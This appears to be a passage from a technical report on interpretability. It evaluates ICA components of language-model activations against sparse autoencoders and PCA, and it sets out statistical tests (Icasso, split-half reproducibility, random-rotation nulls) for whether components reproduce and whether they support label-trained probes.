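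### Four occurrences of "bank"

In the paragraph that uses "bank" in two senses, all four occurrences of the word start from the same token embedding, because an embedding depends only on the token. By layer 8 of GPT-2 Small they have come apart. These are the five strongest components at each occurrence in that layer, by their working labels:

| Occurrence | Strongest components |
|---|---|
| 1, financial | Financial; place or building; early in document; follows "the"; dollar or euro |
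| 2, river | Water; follows "on"; financial; place or building; place or location |
| 3, financial | Financial; follows "a"; place or building; no clear label; water |
| 4, river | Place or building; follows "a"; financial; repetition; company or brand |

The financial component is among the top five at all four occurrences, including the one where a character sits on a grassy bank beside the water. The water component appears at one river occurrence and one financial occurrence. In layer 10, the grassy bank occurrence activates components for crouching, body movement and fields. Liu and Han read these as parts of a scene, not as a single feature for riverbanks.

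In layer 6, ICA finds another component that responds to a financial context. It stays near zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In the sentence about the bank, it becomes active at "bank" and remains active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Distinguishing the two senses of "bank" takes more than this one component, because the distinction also depends on water, posture and place.

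A probe could combine all of these, giving positive weights to finance and negative weights to water and body movement. Liu and Han didn't train one, so the example doesn't measure how much ICA loses. It also doesn't rule out a single component that separates the senses numerically. If the scores had nothing to do with meaning, a component would still rank both financial tokens above or below both river tokens one time in three, so about 256 of the 768 components would separate the four tokens perfectly by chance. A proper test would need hundreds of sentences containing "bank", with the sense clear from the words before it.

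### Predicting a class from a few components

Sparse probing is that kind of test for other classes. Liu and Han used the version in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures for evaluating SAEs. One of its datasets contains news articles, with classes such as world news. The procedure computes every component's score at every token and averages the scores over each article. It ranks the components by the difference between their mean scores in the two classes in the training data, then trains a linear probe on only the top $k$ components and tests it on new articles.

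The procedure therefore uses labels twice, to choose the components and to set the probe's weights. ICA provides only the axes. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that ICA has put most of the class signal on one axis, which someone with labels can identify. It doesn't mean that someone browsing the components without labels would notice that axis.

The difference between the accuracy at $k = 1$ and that of a probe on all components measures how widely the signal is spread. The conservation rule makes this precise for two balanced Gaussian classes. If $m$ components share the signal equally, the best $k$ of them have a squared separation of

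$$d_k^2 = \frac{s}{1 - s/4}, \qquad s = \frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{D^2}{1 + D^2/4},$$

and the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(d_k/2)$. For classes with $D = 3$, this gives:

| Components sharing the signal | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 50$ | All components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 66% | 73% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 61% | 66% | 77% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
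| 100 | 53% | 55% | 58% | 61% | 77% | 93% |

The last column is the same in every row, so a benchmark that reported only full probes would show no difference between a perfectly concentrated class and one spread over a hundred components. Probe accuracy reaches 77% with half of the relevant components, and the other half adds 16 points, because the correlations within each class help most when all the components are present.

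Liu and Han report their accuracies as curves, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, and give no numbers for individual values of $k$ or for a full probe. They state that ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently beat PCA.

ICA also beat ITDA, which Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) propose in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* as an alternative to SAEs that needs less compute. ITDA builds its dictionary from actual activations, adding one whenever the existing entries reconstruct it too poorly. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also outperformed Matryoshka SAEs, which can work with a reduced dictionary. A small dictionary alone therefore does not explain ICA's result.

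The comparison with PCA gives the most direct evidence about the effect of ICA's rotation. ICA and PCA components that span the same space carry the same total class signal, so a difference between them at small $k$ means that one method concentrates the signal in fewer components. On these datasets, ICA does not under-detect class features relative to PCA.

Some of ICA's lead could come from scale. ICA components all have variance one, whereas ordinary PCA scores differ in variance, and Liu and Han don't say whether they rescaled the PCA scores. Ranking unscaled scores by the difference in class means would favour high-variance components, even if they separate the classes poorly. Running the same test on a random rotation of the whitened activations would control for scale.

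ICA also did well partly because each class label applies to a whole text, so scores can be averaged over its tokens. Suppose a component's mean score is 0.1 standard deviations higher in one class. At a single token, its AUROC is 0.53. Averaging over 100 tokens with independent noise raises the difference to one standard deviation and the AUROC to 0.76. Components that each respond to one word can therefore predict the topic of an article, much as word counts can. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. A full probe on averaged activations benefits in the same way.

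Because ICA and PCA scores can be negative, Liu and Han also split each component into a positive side, $\max(s, 0)$, and a negative side, $\max(-s, 0)$, before averaging. This lets a component separate classes that differ only in variance, which a linear probe on averaged activations can't do. In an earlier example, two classes had equal means along a direction but variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5. Averaging the positive side over 100 independent tokens separates those classes with an AUROC of 0.99, because the more variable class has larger positive scores. The difference in variance is real information about the class, but because the procedure can use it, a strong result at $k = 1$ doesn't always show that a component lies along the linear discriminant.

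### Removing components, and the overlap with SAEs

A component can predict a class without affecting how the network, or even another probe, handles that class. Liu and Han examined this with a second SAEBench measure, targeted probe perturbation. They trained a probe for every class in a dataset, set the $N$ components most strongly associated with a target class to zero, rebuilt the activation from the rest and applied all the probes again. Removing a good set of components weakens the target's probe without affecting the others.

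At small and medium $N$, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs on all three models. As $N$ increased, the SAEs caught up and could overtake ICA. Liu and Han attribute this to the size of the dictionaries. At $N = 500$ on GPT-2 Small, the procedure removes up to a third of ICA's 1,536 component sides, which is bound to disturb other classes. The public SAE for the same model has more than 29,000 features, so removing 500 takes out less than 2%.

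This experiment also uses labels to choose what to remove. Its outcome is again a change in probes trained on the activations, which doesn't show that the language model itself behaves differently. Liu and Han advise against relying on this measure alone, citing an audit by David Chanin that found it sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

These results are evidence against the claim that ICA misses more class features than SAEs do. When only a few features are allowed, ICA does about as well as SAEs at prediction and better at targeted removal. The case for SAEs is stronger when a researcher can use many features or needs a rare one, because ICA can't return more components than the activations have dimensions.

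ICA and the SAEs find partly different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE direction with the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Among the 50 audited components in each model, the median was between 0.42 and 0.44, the highest between 0.68 and 0.75, and the lowest between 0.08 and 0.10. The best match to a given direction among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the poorest matches are no better than chance. A typical match in GPT-2 Small is far better than chance, but at a cosine of 0.43 the two directions are still 65 degrees apart.

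Liu and Han also tested whether the nearest SAE feature was active on the component's top example. They list nine cases, three from each model. The SAE feature was inactive in the three cases with the lowest cosines and active in the other six, but it was the most active feature in only two of those six.

Researchers can use such matches to correct labels. A component for female-centred narrative in Gemma had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with an SAE feature that a public website labels as positive affirmations and encouragement. That feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests, 77 on the same sentence about a man and 41 on one about a man who likes cars and football. Neither label is enough to justify using the feature as a detector for the labelled concept without further testing.

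### What labelled methods add

With enough labelled data, a linear probe on the same averaged scores will do at least as well as any single component. The open question is how large the difference is.

Most of the evidence on its size concerns SAEs and other label-free methods. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) runs a search close to the one a researcher would run with ICA components. It takes features trained without labels on an image network, selects the one that best predicts each object class in a labelled dataset, and tests that feature on new images. SAEs recovered the classes better than PCA and k-means, even though all three reconstructed the activations comparably well. A method can therefore capture most of the variance without having an axis for a common object. For example, PCA's component for people responded to only parts of a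 person, and its best component for toilets had no obvious meaning.

*AxBench* (2025) extends the comparison to methods given the concept to look for. To test concept detection, it scores each token in a text and compares the highest score with the text's label. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs come close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark when a supervised pipeline selects and labels the features. Together, the papers suggest that much of the difficulty comes from choosing the right feature, where labels help a lot, and less from the dictionary lacking one.

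*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, focuses on cases where features found without labels should help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. With few examples, for instance, a probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less able to overfit. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has argued that negative results from sparse probing are weak evidence about whether sparse autoencoders decompose activations correctly. He expects that even with a perfect decomposition, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones.

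His argument also applies to ICA, because a probe limited to five components does badly on a class that is a sum of many features, even when the fit is perfect. The theory is therefore hard to test, since low accuracy at small $k$ could come from either a class spread across many components or a failed fit. Interpretable components that each cover part of the class would suggest that the class is spread out.

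The benefit of labels depends on the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares the linear discriminant with the difference between two group means. It treats the latter as unsupervised, although someone still has to supply the two groups. The discriminant's AUROC was higher by 0.002 in 54 easy cases and by 0.117 in 22 hard ones. The simpler method's failures clustered in deception, threat severity, causation and authorization.

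The classes that a difference of means separates poorly aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for ICA, because whitening corrects for uneven noise and a difference of means doesn't. A researcher therefore can't use difference-of-means results to predict which classes ICA will miss.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) includes ICA as a baseline for extracting concepts from language models that classify text. Two other baselines, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, use the classifier itself to find concepts that account for its decisions. HI-Concept also rewards concepts whose removal changes the classifier's predictions. If a method has no classifier of its own to group the task-relevant features, a logistic probe is trained afterwards to select them. As in sparse probing, this step uses labels to select from features that were learned without them.

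Of the three comparisons, only the one with labelled methods supports the claim that ICA under-detects class features, and that support comes mainly from the mathematics and the results for SAEs. A modest extension of *ICA Lens* could measure the shortfall directly. For each class, a researcher could choose the best component on training texts, then compare its AUROC on new texts with that of a probe fitted to the same whitened activations. Repeating the selection with a random rotation would show how much of the component's score comes from choosing the best of 768. It would also be important to report each class separately, because an average over eight datasets can hide the difference between a class that ICA isolates and one that it spreads over a hundred components.

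## How to test whether components reproduce

Liu and Han flag a component as "stable" when FastICA converges, which means only that the estimate stopped changing on one sample from one starting point. A stronger test is to fit ICA again and check whether the same component reappears. Refitting on the same data from a different starting point tests restart stability, while refitting on different data tests split reproducibility.

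| Property | What changes between fits | Problem it can reveal | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Nothing (one fit) | The algorithm stopped too early | Competing solutions, chance patterns |
| Restart stability | Starting point | Competing solutions | Chance patterns in the sample |
| Split reproducibility | Documents | Chance patterns in the sample | Quirks of the whole corpus |

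Restarts can give false confidence when the sample is small. As shown earlier, a direction that points at one of 10,000 activations can have an excess kurtosis of about 59 by chance. Every restart uses the same 10,000 activations, so ten fits could all return this direction. A fit to 10,000 new activations would be unlikely to return it.

Bootstrapping, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original with replacement, helps only partly. A given activation is missing from 37% of bootstrap samples, so a spike that depends on it could still appear in the other 63%. If the spike depends on a hundred tokens from one document, almost every bootstrap sample will contain between 70 and 130 copies of those tokens, so resampling tokens hardly tests the component.

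### Icasso

*ICASSO* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) describes software that fits ICA many times and groups the resulting components. The user chooses whether each run gets a new random start, a bootstrap sample or both. If 15 runs return 20 components each, there are 300 estimates to compare.

The similarity of two estimates is the absolute correlation between their scores, so arbitrary signs don't matter. If the rows of $\hat{W}$ are the reading directions from all the runs, scaled so that every score has variance one, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, then

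$$R = \hat{W}\,\Sigma\,\hat{W}^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = |r_{ij}|.$$

Icasso then builds clusters by average linkage. It starts with every estimate on its own and keeps merging the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. The user decides where to stop, and Himberg and Hyvärinen suggest starting with as many clusters as the data have dimensions. Each cluster $C$ gets a quality index, the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all the estimates outside it:

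$$I_q(C) = \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C}\sigma_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|\,|C'|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in C'}\sigma_{ij},$$

where $C'$ contains the estimates outside $C$. If every run returns exactly the same component, its cluster has an index of 1.

They tried this on two minutes of magnetic brain recordings (MEG) from 122 sensors, reduced to 20 dimensions by PCA. The recording included deliberate artifacts, so several sources were known in advance. With 15 random starts, the two most stable clusters were eye movements, the third was the heartbeat, the fifth and sixth were biting muscles, and the seventh was a digital watch. The fourth was just as dependable in repeated experiments, but nobody could explain it. They published a longer article with Esposito in 2004. According to SciCrunch, a registry of research software, that article's experiments on MEG and functional MRI (fMRI) also produced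 some reliable components without an obvious interpretation.

The quality index works for ranking clusters, but it can be high even when the components are not determined. Suppose two components lie in a plane where every orientation fits equally well, so each run returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair. After these pairs are sorted into two clusters, the members of each cluster span about 90 degrees, and their average similarity to each other is $8/\pi^2$, or 0.81. In 20 dimensions, their average similarity to components outside the cluster is only about 0.02, so the index is about 0.8.

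A cluster with a single member has a similar problem, because the formula counts an estimate's similarity to itself, which makes the first term 1. Even if the estimate resembles nothing in the other runs, its index in 20 dimensions is about 0.83. It is therefore important to check both the index of each cluster and how many runs contributed to it.

The number of clusters is also uncertain. On one set of MEG runs, three standard measures of clustering gave 9, 12 and 21 as the best number. Himberg and Hyvärinen leave the choice to the user, who can inspect a two-dimensional map of the estimates. Inspection is reasonable for 20 components but would be slow for the 768 in each layer of GPT-2 Small, where fifteen runs on one layer give 11,520 estimates. A computer could process the resulting similarity matrix of 133 million entries more easily than a person could inspect the map.

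### Testing against random rotations

To decide whether two components are similar enough to count as a match, we need to know how similar they would be by chance. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, fit ICA separately to recordings from several people, or from several sessions with one person. They count a component as significant if it appears in similar enough form in at least two datasets.

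Their null hypothesis is that whitening succeeded but the rotation did not. Each dataset's components are then a uniformly random rotation in the whitened space, unrelated to those of any other dataset. This covers a complete failure of the algorithm as well as datasets with nothing in common. Let $\gamma$ be the absolute cosine between two components in a whitened space of $d$ dimensions. Under the null hypothesis,

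$$t = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{d-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

follows Student's t-distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom (ignoring the sign). This gives a p-value for any similarity without simulation.

With many components, some pairs will look similar by chance. The method therefore starts a cluster only when the similarity between two components is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one false cluster. It uses a looser test to add components from further datasets, limiting the proportion added wrongly. The first test is stricter because claiming a component that doesn't exist is a worse mistake than adding one wrong member to a real cluster.

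Two datasets with 20 components each give 400 pairs, and a pair needs a cosine of at least 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of pairs. Two sets of 768 components give 589,824 pairs, but a cosine of 0.19 is enough because random directions are much closer to perpendicular in 768 dimensions than in 20.

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, extended the test to the components' values, such as the strength of a brain network at each point in an fMRI scan. Neighbouring points in a scan are correlated, so chance similarities are larger than they would be if the points were independent. They therefore estimated an effective dimension from the data, equal to one over the average squared similarity between components of different datasets. Real matches don't distort this estimate,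 because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared similarities unchanged.

They simulated 12 subjects, half of whom shared half of their 40 components, and set both error rates to 10%. The proportion of wrongly added components was always clearly below 10%. The probability of a false cluster stayed near or below 10% in most settings but reached 15% with heavy-tailed noise. This is a reason for caution with language models, whose activations have many heavy-tailed directions.

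On resting-state fMRI from ten people, the results depended on how many dimensions PCA kept for each person and on the rule for building clusters:

| Dimensions per person | Rule for adding a component to a cluster | Clusters | Components in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Close to one member | 25 | 36% |
| 48 | Close to every member | 36 | 31% |
| 75 | Close to every member | 93 | 49% |
| 25 | Close to every member | 18 | 30% |

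All four rows use the 5% level. Even in the best row, about half the components had no significant counterpart in any other person. Some of these missing matches must reflect differences between people's brains, so the percentages don't predict how many components would match between two parts of one text corpus.

The number of dimensions also affects which components reproduce. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar cite earlier work in which a well-known brain network appeared as one component when the data had 10 dimensions and as up to four when they had 50. Each part may reproduce well even though no component represents the whole network. A label such as toxicity could also be split across several components, so the compared fits should have the same number of components.

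Their test also does not distinguish artefacts from other components. A blink looks much the same in every session, and a copyright notice looks much the same in every part of a web corpus. If ICA finds a component for copyright notices in two parts of the corpus, the component is real but may be of no interest.

### A split test for activations

The method doesn't require separate people or sessions. Hyvärinen, in *ISCTEST*, the page that distributes the code, advises users with one dataset to split it in two and fit ICA to each part. He also warns that the code expects ordinary ICA results and is incompatible with Icasso. For activations, a split test could run as follows:

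1. Divide the documents at random into parts A, B and C, with most of them in A and B. All tokens from one document go into the same part.
2. Fit ICA to A and to B from different random starts, with separate centring and whitening.
3. Apply both fits to C, which neither has used, and compute the absolute correlation between every component of A and every component of B.
4. Match the components one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible.
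5. Repeat the matching on data with no reproducible components, to see what correlations arise by chance.

The data must be split into halves by document. Liu and Han's sample averaged about a hundred token positions per document, so splitting the positions at random would put about 50 from a typical document in each half. A component that responds only to one document would then appear in both halves and seem to reproduce. Near-identical documents cause the same problem, so duplicates should be removed before the split.

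Separate whitening matters because whitening is part of the fit. A few enormous activations in A can distort A's covariance matrix, and that distortion shouldn't affect B's fit. If both fits used one whitening matrix computed from the combined data, the test would miss errors from whitening.

Neither fit could have adapted to the scores from part C. Comparing scores is also safer than comparing reading directions. Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. One fit's reading direction is (0, 1) and the other's is (0.1, 1). These directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.995, but the correlation between the scores is only 0.45 because the first coordinate contributes most of the variance in the second fit's scores, despite its small weight.

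The one-to-one matching prevents several components of A from being matched to the same component of B. Standard assignment algorithms quickly find the best overall pairing for 768 components. Recording each component's excess kurtosis on C also helps identify spikes that were accidents of the sample. If a component's excess kurtosis was 59 on A but is near zero on C, its spike was such an accident.

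### What counts as a match

The best match always looks better than a typical one, because it is the largest of many. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ absolute values from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln(2m)}$, so the best of $m$ random directions has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{d}}.$$

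For $m = d = 768$, the formula gives 0.14. It overestimates somewhat, especially in few dimensions, so the table also gives the median of the best match, calculated from the exact distribution of each cosine. The last column is the Bonferroni threshold. Under the null hypothesis, there is at most a 5% chance that at least one pair exceeds it.

| Dimensions and components | Rough formula | Median best match | Threshold for any pair |
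|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 768 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be remarkable in a full-dimensional fit to GPT-2 Small but ordinary in a 16-component fit, the smallest that Liu and Han accept for difficult layers. A fixed cut-off is therefore not equally strict in layers with different component counts.

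Random rotations take little compute to generate, so a researcher can keep the two whitening maps, replace both rotations with random ones, and repeat the scoring and matching a thousand times. The results show what unrelated components would look like after the same matching.

Gaussian data give a second, more complete null. The researcher draws two Gaussian samples with the same covariance matrix as the activations and the same sizes as A and B, then runs the whole procedure on them, including any dimension reduction. Gaussian data have no independent components for ICA to identify, so any agreement comes from the procedure. For example, if PCA reduces each part to its 32 leading dimensions, both fits may keep nearly the same 32. We should then expect a median best match of about 0.40 by chance, even though the activations have 768 dimensions. The Gaussian draws are independent of each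 other, though, so this null can't detect a component that depends on one document, and only the split by document guards against that.

In high dimensions, a significant match can still be poor. Two scores with a correlation of 0.19 share less than 4% of their variance. Suppose fits A and B both estimate the same true component, with independent errors of the same size. If each estimate has a cosine of $c$ with the true component, the correlation between the estimates is $r = c^2$. A match of 0.5 therefore means that each estimate is 45 degrees from the true component. If the other components mixed into the estimates are Gaussian, each estimate has only $c^4 = r^2$, or a quarter, of the true component's excess kurtosis. At a match of 0.9, each estimate is 18 degrees away and has 81% of the excess kurtosis.

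A fit to half the data is noisier than a fit to all of it, so the split test somewhat understates how well the full fit would reproduce. Dividing the documents into ten parts instead of two would show how many parts contain a given component, but each fit would use only a tenth of the data. Two halves are better for the weak signals in this report.

### Components that rotate among themselves

Some components fail the split test although the space they span reproduces. Consider two independent sources, each with excess kurtosis $\kappa$. If ICA returns them rotated by an angle $\varphi$, the sum of their kurtoses is

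$$2\kappa\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2 2\varphi\right).$$

A rotation of 10 degrees lowers this sum by 6%. For two Laplace sources, with $\kappa = 3$, the drop is 0.35, which is easy to detect. For two sources with $\kappa = 0.05$, it is only 0.006. The standard error of a kurtosis estimate from half a million activations is about 0.007, so the correct rotation is hard to distinguish from one that is 10 degrees off, and the estimated angle may change from one sample to another.

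The problem grows with the number of weak components, because each can rotate toward all the others. For $m$ nearly Gaussian components with the same excess kurtosis, symmetric FastICA with the kurtosis contrast has an expected squared error in large samples of about

$$\sin^2\theta \approx \frac{3(m-1)}{n\kappa^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between a component and its estimate. With 100 components, $n = 500{,}000$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the typical error is 14 degrees and the match between two such fits should be about 0.94. At $\kappa = 0.05$ the error is 29 degrees and the match about 0.76. At $\kappa = 0.02$ the formula gives a value above 1, which means that the sample no longer determines the components. Their matches fall to what chance gives within a 100-dimensional space, about 0.27. These figures assume independent activations and a search that reaches the right neighbourhood,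 so real fits are likely to do worse.

The subspace spanned by these 100 components can nevertheless be well determined. Suppose the other 668 components have Laplace distributions. Rotating a weak component toward a strong one then greatly reduces its kurtosis, so the weak subspace barely changes between fits. By the same kind of large-sample calculation, every direction in one fit's weak subspace lies within about 11 degrees of the other fit's weak subspace.

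Principal angles measure this kind of agreement. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, in the same whitened coordinates. The singular values of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest is the highest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each later value is the highest among directions perpendicular to those already used. If all the cosines are near 1, the subspaces are nearly the same, even if the two fits divided them into different components. On part C, the canonical correlations between the two groups of scores give the same information.

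This test needs its own null distribution because large subspaces overlap by chance. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have a largest cosine of about 0.67. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces must share at least 32 dimensions, so their 32 largest cosines are 1. Therefore, the smallest cosines or the average squared cosine are more informative than the largest cosines.

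In a full-dimensional fit, the unstable components span whatever the stable ones leave over, because ICA components are perpendicular in whitened coordinates. If the 668 strong components reproduce, the remaining 100-dimensional subspace must reproduce too, so its principal angles add no evidence that it contains anything meaningful. A more useful test is to look for smaller groups within the remainder, such as five components of A that together match five components of B. The groups should be chosen using only A and B, and the principal angles measured on C. The same grouping procedure should also be run on Gaussian data.

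### Why a stability filter can remove a class

Discarding every component that fails the split test before looking for classes removes chance patterns. It also favours strongly non-Gaussian components, so it may discard a class direction that is only weakly non-Gaussian.

The clearest case is a class that makes up 21.1% of the data, the blind share for kurtosis. Even if the classes are $D = 4$ apart, a kurtosis search can't distinguish the linear discriminant from the Gaussian directions around it. Each fit divides the class signal differently among its weak components, and none of them reproduces. A linear probe trained on enough labels in each part would find almost the same direction in both.

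Weakly separated balanced classes are also at risk of being filtered out. At $D = 1$ the excess kurtosis is −0.08. If all 100 components had this kurtosis, the formula above would give a match of about 0.91 between fits to half a million activations. At $D = 0.75$, where the AUROC is still 0.70, the kurtosis is −0.03 and the match drops to about 0.36. A filter at 0.8 would keep the class at $D = 1$ and lose the one at $D = 0.75$, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.06.

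The total class signal in a subspace, the sum of the squared gaps $\delta_i^2$, doesn't have this problem, because rotating the components within the subspace leaves it unchanged. A researcher can split the components into stable and unstable groups, then use labelled texts from C to measure how much of the class signal falls in each. With 1,000 independent examples per class, 100 components with no class signal would give a sum of about 0.2 from sampling error alone, while a balanced class with $D = 3$ has a total of 2.77. If most of this total lies in the unstable group, discarding that group would hide a class that the activations clearly contain.

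### What stability experiments have found

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant restart test. It uses sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. The researchers fitted 32-component ICA to English sentences together with their translations, then looked for the component whose scores differed most between a sentence and its translation, which they call the peak. The peak is close to a class-discriminative feature for language, in an exactly balanced dataset.

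The stability test covered four embedding models and ten languages, with ICA fitted from eight random starts for each of the 40 combinations. The peak component was consistent across restarts in 36 of them: all ten languages in both LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large, nine in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and seven in bge-m3.

In one of the unstable cases, bge-m3 with Ukrainian, six of the eight fits agreed on the peak. The other two agreed with each other but not with the six, so 16 of the 28 possible pairs of fits agreed. ICA apparently has two solutions here, and a researcher who ran it once could not tell which one it had returned.

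Myntti and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly the difference between languages concentrates in a few components, and it was more stable than the components themselves. The coefficient is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when one component accounts for the whole difference. Its standard deviation across restarts was less than 1% of its mean in 39 of the 40 combinations, and just above 1% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with Finnish. So two fits can give similar values for how concentrated a class signal is even when they place it in different directions.

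These results show that ICA can repeatedly find a language direction under favourable conditions. The test needed models and data with a clear peak, so it doesn't cover cases where ICA found none. In preliminary experiments, larger numbers of components gave no peak or failed to converge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small, uniform datasets. They also compared the entries of the reading vectors rather than the scores, and the example with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 shows how much these can differ. Most importantly, all eight fits used the same sentences, so the experiment measures restart stability but not split reproducibility.

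In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) fit ICA to different samples to find groups of neurons that a compressed model should keep, rather than to test whether components reproduce. Because a neuron's group can vary with the input text, they divided 3,200 text samples into sets of 40, extracted 128 components from each set, and kept every neuron that any run had selected.

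Keeping every neuron that any run selects makes sense when the main concern is losing an important one, but it is the opposite of a reproducibility test. If each run has a 1% chance of selecting a given neuron by accident, that neuron has a 55% chance of being kept after 80 runs. The compressed model predicted text most accurately with about 1,500 samples, so adding more runs did not always help. A consistency test on the same fits would have shown which components appear in several sets of text.

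The evidence on restarts is less encouraging for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different random seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The popular TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, depended more on the seed than an older design. Chance agreement is negligible at this scale because, by the rough formula, the best match among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only 0.08.

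Song and colleagues argued in the same year that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a goal. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one and averaged the similarities of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached an average of 0.80 on language-model activations. This figure can't be compared directly with the 30%, because the 30% counts shared features while the 0.80 averages similarity over all pairs.

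We also can't conclude from these figures that ICA is more stable than SAEs, because the ICA test tracked one prominent component out of 32, whereas the SAE studies covered entire dictionaries with thousands of features, many of them rare. A fair comparison would fit both methods to the same activations, match every direction, and report results separately for common and rare features. It would also repeat each fit on separate sets of documents, because SAEs trained from different seeds on the same text can learn the same chance patterns from it, just as ICA restarts can.

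## When agreement with ICA supports a feature found with labels

If an ICA component reproduces across data splits and gives nearly the same scores as a probe trained to detect toxicity, the match can be good evidence that the probe's direction reflects something in the network rather than a quirk of the labelled examples. ICA does not use the labels, so it cannot overfit them, and the match is therefore unlikely to be an accident of label fitting. Each step of this argument depends on how the researcher collected and used the data.

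Testing the probe on new labelled texts already shows whether it has merely memorised its training set, but this is a much weaker check on its direction. Suppose two classes have $D = 4$ in 768 dimensions, with 100 labelled examples of each and a known within-class covariance. A direction computed from the two class means then reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on new examples, even though it lies about 44 degrees from the linear discriminant in coordinates where each class has equal variance in every direction. ICA needs no labels, so it can use far more activations, and a matching component may locate the direction more precisely than the probe did.

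### Where the argument can fail

ICA can depend on labels indirectly if someone trained the network on them. *Identification and Visualization of the Underlying Independent Causes* (de la Torre, Valls and colleagues, 2018) studies a network that grades eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale. The researchers applied ICA to the 64 numbers in the network's last feature layer. A linear classifier on three of the components scored 0.790 on a measure of agreement with the doctors' grades, against 0.800 for the full network. But training had shaped those 64 numbers to predict the grade. The components therefore show how the network organises what it learned, and can't independently confirm that the grades correspond to something in the images. Applying ICA to a language model fine-tuned on toxicity labels has the same problem.

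Labels also influence ICA through the choice of data. If the toxic texts come from a gaming forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia, ICA fitted to the combined set may find the difference in source even though it uses no labels. Trying several layers and component counts and keeping the combination that best matches the feature found with labels also lets the labels influence the result.

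Using labels to choose the best component can cause overfitting even when ICA was fitted without labels. With 200 examples per class and 768 components unrelated to the class, the best component typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.60 on the examples used to choose it, but only 0.5 on new examples.

Fitting both methods to the same activations creates another problem, because they then share sampling noise. Suppose a researcher uses 10,000 activations, half of them from toxic texts, and 100 of the toxic ones come from a single document. If those 100 lie ten standard deviations out along a direction for the document's topic, the excess kurtosis along it is 23.5, so ICA is likely to find it. The document also moves the toxic mean along this direction by 0.14 standard deviations after whitening, which is seven standard errors if one treats the activations as independent. The component therefore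 passes a strict test for a class difference, even though the difference comes from one document that happened to be toxic.

More data won't remove a confound, which is some other property that differs between the classes. Topic, length and source can all be strongly non-Gaussian and related to toxicity, and then both methods find them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed experimentally that methods meant to find what a language model knows without using labels produced classifiers for some other prominent feature instead. The paper also proved that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition used by a leading method, contrast-consistent search. ICA has a different objective but the same weakness, since it doesn't favour the concept a researcher has in mind.

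All three retinopathy components contributed to the predicted grade, but only one matched the visible lesions almost perfectly. The other two included regularities not directly related to the lesions, and de la Torre and colleagues concluded that ICA had separated lesion information from things like blink artefacts and noise. They had to look at the parts of the image that drove each component, because agreement with the grade would not have shown which one matched the lesions.

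### What a match is worth, and what a failure is worth

Suppose the researcher gives even odds that the probe's direction is a real feature of the activations instead of an accident of label fitting. Suppose also that ICA matches 30% of real features and 2% of false ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for language models. After a match, the probability that the feature is real is

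$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = 94\%.$$

After a failure to match, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.98} = 42\%.$$

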